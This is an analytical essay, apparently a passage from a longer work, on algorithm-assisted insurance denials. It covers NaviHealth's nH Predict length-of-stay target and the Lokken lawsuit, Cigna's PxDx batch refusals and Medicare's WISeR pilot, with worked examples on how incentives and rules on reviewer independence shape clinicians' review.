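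Pooling gives a case manager some freedom, because a patient who recovers quickly offsets one who doesn't. The 2023 goal also counted "short stays", which the 2022 document did not mention. In these, a patient goes home early by choice or soon returns to hospital. Counting them makes the target easier to reach, but a patient who deteriorates and goes back to hospital then improves the case manager's score.

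Luck matters too, and a calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much. A case manager with 27 patients at a time and 17-day stays would see nearly 600 patients a year. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but individual patients' needs typically differ from them by eight days (the standard deviation), independently of one another. Suppose also that every patient stays exactly as long as necessary. Over 600 patients, the total would then typically differ from the forecast by

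8 × √600 ≈ 196 days, or 1.9% of 10,200 forecast days.

Narrowing the target from 3% to 1% would raise the share of case managers who miss it by chance from about 6% to about 30%, even if none of them kept a patient a day too long.

A NaviHealth spokesperson defended the 1% target to STAT, saying it was based on company-wide data. Across hundreds of thousands of patients, the random differences would nearly cancel out, and a 1% gap could be a sensible warning that either the forecasts or the reviews had gone wrong. But the document STAT describes set out one case manager's goals for the year, and a presentation to a larger group of employees tracked their monthly results against the target. A case manager has far fewer patients in a single month, so luck affects the results even more. The group met the target early in 2023 and drifted above it in the summer.

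### What happened to staff who objected

The clearest disagreements concerned patients on intravenous drugs. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care, which can justify a nursing-home stay. In 2021 NaviHealth employees in at least two states complained in internal messages that physician reviewers were ending coverage for patients the employees had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics when the algorithm's discharge date arrived. One employee had raised a case twice, and the reviewer still denied it.

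When complaints arose about one physician reviewer, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The supervisor added that staff should keep documenting their cases, since some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases. A senior clinical manager later told STAT that the company was not aware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a file. Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, which helps patients with their coverage, said that nobody could tell whether the denials broke Medicare's rules without knowing the details of each case.

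Former staff said managers questioned whether employees needed retraining if they repeatedly tried to extend stays beyond the forecast. Some said they could be fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only former case manager STAT named, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals. The company had first put her on a performance plan. Her goals included the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines, which she said she missed because of her caseload. Her account supports the claim that missing the target had consequences, but it doesn't establish that she was fired for that alone.

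Lynch also described a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who could not yet climb the stairs at home when his forecast date came. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home's staff had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. The director of rehabilitation thought the idea absurd. But Lynch herself did not think Medicare's rules supported a longer stay, so her judgement conflicted with the rules as well as with her employer.

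NaviHealth gave staff scripts for arguments with nursing homes. If a home objected to discharging a patient with a feeding tube, the case manager was to cite Medicare's rule that the tube had to supply 26% of the patient's daily calories to count as skilled care. If a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, the case manager was to reply that the forecast came from a comparison with similar patients, adjusted for severity, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" That question puts the burden on the nurse to show that the average does not apply. A spokesperson said the scripts were meant to draw out evidence that could justify a longer stay.

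Patients who disagreed could appeal quickly to an external reviewer, a contractor that works for Medicare and not for the insurer, and many won. But NaviHealth could then review the same patient again. One former case manager said that a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, and that a new denial nearly always followed, so the patient gained only three or four days. Gloria Bent said she won two appeals for her husband Gary, who was recovering from brain surgery, then lost a third that followed within days. He went home with a fever and was soon back in hospital with bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth told STAT that it sometimes issued repeated denials because an obstacle to going home, such as a missing wheelchair ramp, had been dealt with, and sometimes because it disagreed with the contractor.

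Supervisors also judged individual case managers by how many of their patients appealed, even though appeals were an outside check on NaviHealth's decisions. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that she had too many appeals and asking whether she had found out why her patients were appealing. The company said it asked patients about their appeals to improve its service.

### Incentives and authority more than culture

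The case managers who spoke to STAT had read the files, thought that patients needed more care and told colleagues so. They had not adopted their side's view, as the forensic experts in the Murrie experiment had. But objecting put their jobs at risk, and the physician usually overruled them when they did object, which lowered the last two of the four rates in the worked illustration.

Of the four causes of weak review, career pressure and lack of authority are the best documented in this case. Training was also among the causes present. After the purchase, UnitedHealth's Optum division standardised training in ways that, according to clinical staff, favoured the cheapest type of care and the forecast date, though evidently not everyone was persuaded.

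People who talk to reporters are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy, so the interviews call for some caution. STAT interviewed five former employees for its July 2023 story and three for its November one, out of a workforce that now includes about 2,000 case managers and admission reviewers. Other employees may have accepted the company's reasons and had nothing to report. One former care coordinator approved of the algorithm and shared its respectable rationale of getting people home sooner, where most want to be and where they run less risk of infection. The internal messages are stronger evidence than the interviews, since employees wrote them to each other at the time.

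Much less is known about the physicians. A supervisor said one of them did not read everything, which could reflect overwork, automation bias or a belief that most extensions are wasteful. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, told STAT that NaviHealth's physicians rarely seemed to know much about his patients. He also said he often talked them into approving care, which suggests they were not only following a computer.

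The company put the target in writing, so it clearly wanted stays to match the forecasts, but that does not prove that anyone wanted the review of individual patients to fail. An executive could sincerely believe that the forecasts were good and that variation was waste. Patrick Conway, who ran the Optum unit above NaviHealth, admired Toyota's manufacturing system, in which managers try to eliminate work that adds little value. The stories do not settle whether senior managers knew that the target was overriding sound medical judgement and left it in place anyway.

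### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth told STAT that NaviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor rewarded employees for doing so. It said that medical directors made the adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the company judged staff on a wide range of factors. Its spokesperson said that the target was one of several measures, that supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed it, and that they did not apply it to individual patients.

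In its February 2026 court filing, UnitedHealth Group added that Congress had designed Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans could control costs. It offered to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. If the documents do show this, they would rule out one obvious source of pressure on the physicians.

The company also argued that the case managers' performance measures were irrelevant, since case managers cannot deny care. This is its weakest argument, because by its own description physicians never review the stays that case managers approve. The number of denials therefore depends on how many stays they refer to physicians. Suppose case managers approve 80 of 100 stays and refer the other 20, and physicians deny half of those, or 10. If a target leads case managers to refer 40 and physicians still deny half,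 there will be 20 denials, even though the physicians have not changed their standards or seen a forecast.

On this account, coordinators could approve extensions themselves, but the target penalised them for doing so. If STAT's version is right and the physician also had to agree to extensions, the coordinators never had that authority. Either way, having an independent physician at the end of the process does not protect the coordinators' earlier judgement.

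The company admits in the filing that from 2019 until May 2023, when naviHealth ended the practice, staff who handled requests for nursing home admission ran an nH Predict report when they referred a case to a medical director. This casts some doubt on its claim to have kept the forecast separate from the denial. UnitedHealth maintains that the physicians never relied on the tool to deny these requests. That may be true, but it is hard to see why staff had to run the report at referral if it played no part in the medical director's review.

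### Why 90% is not an error rate

On 14 November 2023, the day STAT published its story on the 1% target, the estates of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company knowingly used a model with a "90% error rate". The complaint does not support that figure.

The figure rests on an allegation that patients or their families win more than 90% of their appeals, whether internal or before a judge. The plaintiffs make this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both numbers were right, out of 100,000 denials patients would appeal about 200 and win about 180, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800.

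The overall share of wrong denials depends mostly on those:

share wrong = (share appealed × share of appeals won) + (share not appealed × share of those that are wrong)

= (0.002 × 0.9) + (0.998 × unknown)

If every successful appeal counts as a wrong denial, the first term is 0.18%. The total could be anywhere between that and 99.98%. It would be 90% only if the denials that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones. They probably were not, since patients with strong cases, or with a determined relative and a lawyer, are more likely to appeal. But some of the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, so the difference between the two error rates could be smaller than this suggests.

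Measuring the error rate of nH Predict would require comparing its forecasts of length of stay with the time patients actually needed. Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not measure it, because a case manager and a physician act between the forecast and the denial. Appeals are also an unreliable measure of wrong denials, since a patient can win because they supplied new records or lose despite being right. nH Predict forecast a 15-day stay for Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare patient with a broken leg. Her family lost two appeals, one of them to an outside body, before a judge ordered the insurer to pay for her whole stay of nearly three months.

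The complaint takes the 0.2% figure from a study of insurance that people buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which is a different market from Medicare Advantage. According to data from Medicare's contractors, reported by STAT, patients across all Medicare Advantage plans filed about 96,000 fast-track appeals against the end of rehabilitation services in 2020 and more than 227,000 in 2022. An appeal rate can't be calculated from these figures without the number of denials, but appeals of this kind were not rare. STAT also found that most denials of skilled nursing care that were appealed were eventually overturned, which is a good reason to look harder at the denials nobody contested.

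By January 2026 the plaintiffs were using another figure for the share of appeals that succeed. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) puts it at over 80%, and only for denials of prior authorisation, the approval an insurer gives before care begins. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) disputes that this describes its own denials, and suggests that the complaint's data on appeals appear to cover the whole market.

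A more useful figure in the plaintiffs' motion is UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay, which counts denials whether or not patients appealed. A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that this rate rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise coincides with the arrival of NaviHealth but also with the pandemic, and UnitedHealth points out that the subcommittee examined other automated tools as well. Denials became much more common, but the figures don't show how many were wrong. They also can't show the effect of the 1% target, because they end in 2022 and the company introduced the target in 2023.

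### A right to individual assessment

In *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 case about Medicare payments for physical therapy in nursing homes, a judge held that each patient was entitled to an assessment based on the facts of their own case. The government could not let the companies that processed claims apply "blanket rules" that no law authorised. Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, told STAT that putting forecasts into performance goals conflicts with this ruling. NaviHealth replied that its physicians do make individual assessments.

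The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) made this point explicit for algorithms in a Medicare Advantage rule issued in April 2023, which took effect in January 2024. Insurers must decide whether care is medically necessary based on each patient's circumstances, and may not rely on software that ignores them. They may apply their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established and evidence supports the insurer's criteria. CMS explained that an insurer may still use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end payment based on the prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

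The rule bars the crudest practice, which is stopping payment because the date the computer predicted has arrived. It offers less protection against a target, because a company can have a clinician reassess every patient and still grade the staff who prepare the cases on how closely outcomes match the prediction. CMS's principle covers the grounds for a decision, but the pressure on a case manager may come from the next performance review. Rules on the independence of claims reviewers, where they exist, address that pressure more directly.

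CMS planned to begin enforcement audits in January 2024 at companies that together covered 88% of people in Medicare Advantage. The available penalties were fines, which are usually small compared with a health plan's income, and a ban on enrolling new members, which the agency rarely imposes.

On 8 November 2023, before the rule took effect, NaviHealth managers told staff who screened requests for nursing home admission that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters" and could use more discretion. Previously, the screeners could not approve requests for certain groups and had to send them to a physician. These groups included most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home and people whose dementia affected their ability to benefit from therapy. One current and one former employee said the physicians usually denied these requests. The company disputed this but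 also said it did not know its denial rates.

The new instructions came close to the remedy that the staff's complaints called for, because they gave authority back to people who had seen the records. A current employee said colleagues were astonished. NaviHealth said that an internal review had prompted the change, not federal scrutiny. But the instructions covered who could enter a nursing home, not how long they could stay, and STAT reported no change to the 1% target. The same employee said that managers soon asked screeners to record their approvals of long-term residents in a spreadsheet, which the employee refused to do. The company's spokesperson knew of no such instruction. If managers did give it, staff could have taken it as a warning that their use of the new discretion was being tracked.

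### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, whose estate gave the lawsuit its name, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the *Class Action Complaint*, UnitedHealth paid for his nursing-home care for 19 days that July, then stopped, saying further days were "not medically necessary". His physical therapist's notes recorded weakness and limited movement. The plaintiffs allege that the company did not review these records before deciding. They also allege, citing STAT, that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecasts.

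In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the case. Federal Medicare law overrides most state-law claims about coverage, so the court could not decide whether patients deserved more benefits or whether the clinical decisions were reasonable. Two claims survived: breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith under that contract. UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the plaintiffs say it used AI instead.

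The remaining question, whether UnitedHealth kept its promise, is narrower than the one the case managers raised. UnitedHealth may have kept it if a physician read the file before signing each denial, even if the target had pushed too many cases towards that physician. The plaintiffs hope to show that the physicians' decisions were not real ones, so they need to know how the company graded and paid its staff.

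UnitedHealth resisted giving the plaintiffs this information. A personnel manager stated under oath that collecting the records of the 2,300 clinicians now at NaviHealth would take at least 2,300 hours, and that the files might not explain why anyone had been reprimanded or dismissed. The files do not include managers' notes, and a code may record only that a departure was "involuntary". So even with full access, the plaintiffs may struggle to prove how often people lost their jobs over the target. The plaintiffs also complained that UnitedHealth first denied having a "Responsible AI Board", then acknowledged having one called the Artificial Intelligence Review Board.

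On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge largely sided with the plaintiffs on what UnitedHealth must hand over. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary for health care providers, lists the records. They include performance reviews and pay data for both case managers and medical directors, material on the AI review board, and the savings the company expected when it bought NaviHealth. UnitedHealth must also identify the staff who took part in denying coverage to 300 patients. Some of the records go back to January 2017, because the court wanted a baseline to see how policies and employee incentives changed after nH Predict was introduced. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* adds that the records should show whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' judgement.

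The order does not find that it did, but does reject the company's position that the incentives of people who cannot deny care have no bearing on denials. The documents will not be public, so outsiders will learn only what emerges from them in later filings or at a trial.

The plaintiffs argue that members would have paid less for their insurance had they known how UnitedHealth reviewed claims. On 10 August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from challenging prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs replied that the request came more than a year after the deadline and that UnitedHealth had known of their theory since 2023. According to the plaintiffs, UnitedHealth said it had not understood the theory well enough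 to respond earlier. If the defence succeeds, the case could be much less costly for UnitedHealth, even if the plaintiffs prove that it broke its promise about who decides.

In its answer of 4 September 2026, UnitedHealth Group again denied the main allegations and opposed treating the case as a class action, which would let the named plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

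## Clinicians who sign insurance denials at Cigna and in Medicare's WISeR pilot

UnitedHealth's main defence is that a physician makes every decision to refuse payment. How much this protects a patient depends on what the physician does before signing. At Cigna, another of the largest US insurers, former employees said that physicians signed some refusals without opening the patient's file. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published their accounts in 2023 after an investigation with The Capitol Forum that also used internal Cigna records.

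### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It used a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for particular illnesses. When a bill arrived for a test already performed, software flagged the claim if the test did not match the patient's diagnosis. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna that doctor was a medical director, who signed refusals of the flagged claims in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

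According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A company spreadsheet lists 121,000 cases for one medical director in January and February of that year, more than 80,000 for another and more than 63,000 for a third. Former Cigna doctors said these were all refusals. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers, but they are consistent with each other. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours, and the busiest director's share would take about 40. At five minutes each, that director's cases would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. The doctors signed in batches, so the average probably doesn't mean that anyone looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds.

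The savings depended on this speed. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reads it, and former executives said that refusing a claim this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests than to review the claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and it went on to do so. Cigna estimated in an internal presentation that it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If an ordinary review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so refusing them would have saved money only if doctors did not read the files.

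In the worked illustration, the first rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer notices. This system would bring that rate close to zero, so the doctors' pay, courage and authority would hardly matter. Cigna had apparently not asked the doctors to check anything, so "automation bias" is not quite the right name for the problem.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, told ProPublica that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". This is more direct evidence of intent than anything public about UnitedHealth. But Muney says he intended the system to find cheaply the claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, including claims for care that could harm the patient. Another former executive said that some colleagues thought the system might fall into a legal grey zone, and that the legal department approved it. If the former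 staff are right, this was symbolic compliance, because doctors signed the denials without exercising the judgement that the law required.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. That is fair, though the patient may still get a bill for several hundred dollars. The explanation about faster payment does not fit the nerve test, because Cigna was then paying for the test in all conditions without review, according to the same presentation.

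Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* allowed part of the case to proceed. The patients' plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the judge was not persuaded that signing off on a software match met that description. The ruling did not decide whether the patients' allegations are true.

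### Who may refuse in the WISeR pilot

Original Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get approval before a procedure. On 1 January 2026 CMS, the agency in charge of Medicare, began testing such a requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and a type of keyhole surgery on arthritic knees. Doctors can request approval in advance, or carry out the procedure and have the claim reviewed before payment.

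In both cases, the private technology company assigned to each state decides whether the procedure meets Medicare's existing criteria. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the contractors who normally pay Medicare's bills must follow that decision (GAO, 2026). GAO therefore argued that the pilot transfers decision-making authority and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

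CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) gives the reasons for the pilot. Original Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more. An advisory body to Congress estimated that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on services of little value in 2022, and unnecessary surgery can injure people. CMS also cites an earlier scheme that required approval for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips. Researchers found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths after it began, which is a good reason to think prior approval can be safe. CMS normally pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it chose a different arrangement for WISeR.

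The companies' software may approve a request without human involvement, but it may not refuse one alone. CMS (2025) announced that licensed clinicians, "not machines", would make the final decision to refuse. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company that determines that a request does not meet Medicare's criteria must have a clinician conduct a medical review and confirm this before it sends the refusal. A doctor who resubmits a request can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition, such as an orthopaedic surgeon for a knee operation. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington State, tells doctors on its *WISeR Model* web page that a board-certified physician reviews every refusal.

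As designed, WISeR's review is far more serious than PxDx. Clinicians check only the refusals, which is sensible because a mistaken approval costs Medicare money, while a mistaken refusal can leave someone in pain. But the clinician starts from a proposed refusal, which makes automation bias more likely, and works for a company that earns nothing from an approval.

### How contractors earn money from refusals

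CMS pays a WISeR contractor a share of the spending that its refusals avert. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the components, which multiply roughly as follows:

payment per refusal = average regional cost × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

The discount reflects the share of claims that Medicare's regular contractors refused before the pilot, because Medicare would have saved that money anyway. The quality multiplier falls if a contractor is slow or inaccurate.

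CMS built in several safeguards besides clinician review. It audits decisions against Medicare's criteria. It pays the contractor only once for the same patient, service and doctor within 120 days, however many times the contractor denies the request, so a contractor cannot profit from repeated denials like those NaviHealth's patients described. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the contractor pays for each new review. The contractor loses its payment if it later approves the request or the doctor wins an appeal. CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold money or end the contract.

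The quality multiplier has a limited effect on payments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the guide that sets it and found that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a procedure costs $5,000 on average, the discount is 3% and the payment rate is 10% (the cost and payment rate are invented). The contractor then earns $485 per refusal at full quality, or $436.50 after the largest cut. Suppose also that a contractor with 1,000 justified refusals adds 200 unjustified ones, and its score drops to the lowest level.

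| Refusals | Refusals that stand | Quality cut | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 justified | 1,000 | None | $485,000 |
| 200 unjustified added, none reversed | 1,200 | 10% | $523,800 |
| 200 unjustified added, half reversed | 1,100 | 10% | $480,150 |

In this example, the contractor makes money from unjustified refusals if fewer than about 44% of them are reversed, before counting the cost of the extra reviews. The threat of losing the contract may deter it more than the multiplier does, but only if the audits catch the errors.

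Appeals are unlikely to catch many wrong refusals. A doctor cannot appeal directly against a refusal of advance approval, and must first perform the procedure, bill Medicare and receive a denial. If the patient can't risk the bill and the doctor stops resubmitting the request, the contractor keeps its payment. The contractor is therefore paid for refusals that nobody overturns, including some that were correct and some where the doctor gave up.

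GAO quotes the American Medical Association's warning that paying companies by the volume of services they deny creates a clear risk of denying necessary care. GAO said the WISeR pilot's effect on coverage decisions was still unclear.

How the company pays and grades its staff partly determines whether its incentive reaches the clinician. CMS's application document required contractors to disclose their financial interests, show that their ownership created no clear conflict of interest and have a conflict policy for their governing body. It also asked for a process to resolve any conflicts. Its list of requirements does not mention clinicians' pay, bonuses or targets, but the list only gives examples, so the signed agreements may go further.

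### The first months of WISeR

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that it had not had time to finish and test its software and would approve every request automatically until it had done so. CMS kept to its start date. EFF learned this by suing CMS for records in March 2026, and published about 1,000 pages that September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) released more than 800 further pages on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

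EFF's page on the lawsuit shows that the October release includes letters CMS sent to four of the six contractors. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson's article for Newsweek, describes the letters. On 6 February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit is normally three. Later that month CMS learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters on advance requests. Innovaccer's online portal was still not working by a deadline that CMS had already extended by a month, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

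Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Both companies partly blamed a rushed start, and the Ohio warning suggests this explanation has some merit.

These failures affected patients. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, KFF Health News, 2026) describes the case of Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma. For several years, Curry had driven two and a half hours each way to Oklahoma City every quarter for an injection that eased his back pain. In February he arrived and learned that he needed approval, so he had to return about a month later. His clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he didn't go.

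In an April survey of 16 Washington State hospitals, also reported by Hanson, hospitals said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. RISE Health's *Medicare WISeR prior authorization pilot program causing care delays* reports that Washington Post analysts found delays and strain across all six states.

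Most of this is evidence of bad software and administration, and little of it shows whether clinicians reviewed refusals properly. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* also traces some of the delays to the portal in Ohio and to billing mismatches in Arizona. Innovaccer's stopgap favoured patients and would have earned the company nothing.

The records on Virtix, the Washington contractor, are more direct evidence about the reviewers. On 17 March CMS wrote to the company about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the rules. Madley and Wolf (2026), who campaign for an end to the pilot, report in *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* that one contractor in Washington had approved 47% of the requests it decided by 30 March. EFF likewise found that Virtix had refused more requests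 than it approved.

A refusal rate of 53% is high, but CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, and early requests may have lacked documents that doctors did not yet know they needed. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office running the pilot, said CMS expected approval rates to differ at first from those in Medicare Advantage. Judging the clinicians would require knowing how often they disagreed with refusals the software proposed, and how often an outside doctor would have disagreed with the clinicians' decisions.

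Cigna refused too many claims for anyone to have read the files, but the contractors in WISeR could have had time to review every refusal properly. According to EFF, two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. At 15 minutes per medical review, that would be 5,000 hours of work, which about ten full-time clinicians could do in that time. These figures don't show whether the contractors actually reviewed the requests properly.

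CMS's timing rules could also weaken review by encouraging refusals. A clinician with an incomplete file and a three-day limit can comply by refusing, and the contractor gets paid if the doctor does not try again. The Senate Finance Committee (2026), in a background paper for a resolution to repeal the pilot, wrote that contractors often met the deadline by issuing an initial refusal, which forced the doctor to resubmit.

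The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up the resolution. A House committee had approved a spending bill in June that would have cut off WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary funding law that left the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, so Congress could return to the question soon. A 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as services that CMS might add to the pilot.

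### Rules about signatures and rules about independence

Most recent state laws on AI in insurance concern who makes the decision. *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a growing body of such laws. The best-known is California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025. It bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

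SB 1120 specifies what the clinician must consider before signing a denial, so a doctor who approved refusals fifty at a time could not comply with it. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 similarly requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use "independent medical judgment", which means not relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Neither law's requirement for a clinician's decision limits how the insurer pays, grades or promotes that clinician, and CMS's rule for WISeR is similar.

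Maryland already had a similar requirement. When ProPublica described PxDx to the state's insurance regulator, the regulator replied that state law expected company doctors to be objective and flexible in each case, and that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply. By then, Cigna had used the system for more than a decade. Rules about how doctors must reach decisions are hard to enforce when regulators see only the doctors' signatures.

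A federal regulation on employee benefits, 29 CFR 2560.503-1(b)(7), addresses the independence of people who decide claims or advise on them. It prohibits basing decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely a person is to support the denial of benefits, and it covers claims staff as well as medical experts. It applies only to disability benefits, but a companion rule under the Affordable Care Act, 29 CFR 2590.715-2719, applies nearly the same wording to most private health plans.

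Of these rules, this one comes closest to addressing the career pressure that NaviHealth's case managers described. But it leaves a gap, because employers can usually measure something correlated with a willingness to deny instead, such as speed or, at NaviHealth, the difference between a patient's stay and the forecast. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. If those cases were all refusals, as the former doctors said, then the doctor who cleared the most had also refused the most. ProPublica did not report that pay depended on the scorecard. If pay had depended on it, Cigna could have argued that it was rewarding productivity, and a court would have had to decide whether that differed from rewarding a willingness to deny.

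Neither version of the rule applies to Medicare, so neither covers WISeR. Both versions protect individual reviewers but would not stop a customer from paying the reviewers' employer for each refusal.

The Supreme Court took a different approach in *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008). MetLife had stopped paying disability benefits to Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee with a heart condition, because it judged that she could do a desk job. MetLife both decided claims and paid them out of its own funds. The Court held that this double role was a conflict of interest, which judges should weigh as one factor when they review a denial. The conflict counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less, perhaps almost nothing, if the insurer has separated its claims staff from people concerned with its finances or penalises inaccurate decisions regardless of whom they benefit.

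Under *Glenn*, such a wall is optional but helps an insurer in court, which may persuade a company that expects lawsuits to build one. The wall would protect reviewers from a finance manager who wants more denials. It would do less about a shared rationale, because the doctors behind it would still learn the company's criteria and work with colleagues who apply them. The Court also suggested penalizing wrongful approvals and wrongful denials alike, which would address the shared rationale better, provided that someone outside the group decides what counts as an error. WISeR's accuracy scores resemble such penalties, but CMS attached them to a payment that companies can earn only through refusals.

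### When an outside doctor decides

In a PxDx case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no previously documented deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to detect one. He then took the case to external review, where a doctor at MCMC, a company that provides independent medical reviews, read the file and found the test medically necessary. Cigna paid seven months after the test.

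The second Cigna doctor evidently considered something in the records, so the internal appeal was a fuller review than the first decision. The appeal still failed, apparently because the doctor applied a criterion that made little sense for this patient. The case shows how a second company doctor can repeat the first one's mistake even after reading more of the file, though one case cannot show that outside doctors are generally better.

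External review is the only remedy here that changes whom the reviewer works for. The Washington Administrative Code bars review organisations and their reviewers from having any material family, professional or financial tie to the insurer, the patient or the patient's doctor. It is harder to keep reviewers from depending on the insurer's money. Under the federal standards for employers that fund their own health plans, the plan hires the review organisations, but it must contract with at least three and assign cases by rotation or another unbiased method. It also may not offer them financial incentives to uphold denials.

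Outside reviewers seem to reverse denials more often than insurers do. KFF, a health research organisation, found that insurers on the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace reversed 44% of the denials appealed to them in 2023. In California, roughly 70% of the patients who sought the state's independent medical review that year received the treatment they had asked for. That figure includes cases where the insurer gave in before the outside doctor ruled, so it overstates how often those doctors disagreed with the insurer. Some insurers' internal reversal rates are also higher, however. KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partially reversed more than 80% of the denials appealed to them that year.

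The two groups of cases also differ in ways that could produce the gap even if the reviewers did not differ. Suppose 100 patients appeal internally, 50 with strong cases and 50 with weak ones. The insurer's doctors reverse 44 of the strong cases (88%) and none of the weak ones, so their overall reversal rate is 44%. All six patients with remaining strong cases then go on to external review, but only two of the 50 with weak cases do. If the outside doctors reverse strong and weak cases at the same rates as the insurer's doctors, they will reverse an average of about 5.3 of these eight cases, or 66%.

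Selection can also work in the other direction, because internal appeals remove many obvious errors, such as a missing document or a wrong code, and leave harder questions for the outside doctor. Patients may also add new evidence between the two stages. The gap between 44% and 70% could therefore overstate or understate the effect of independence.

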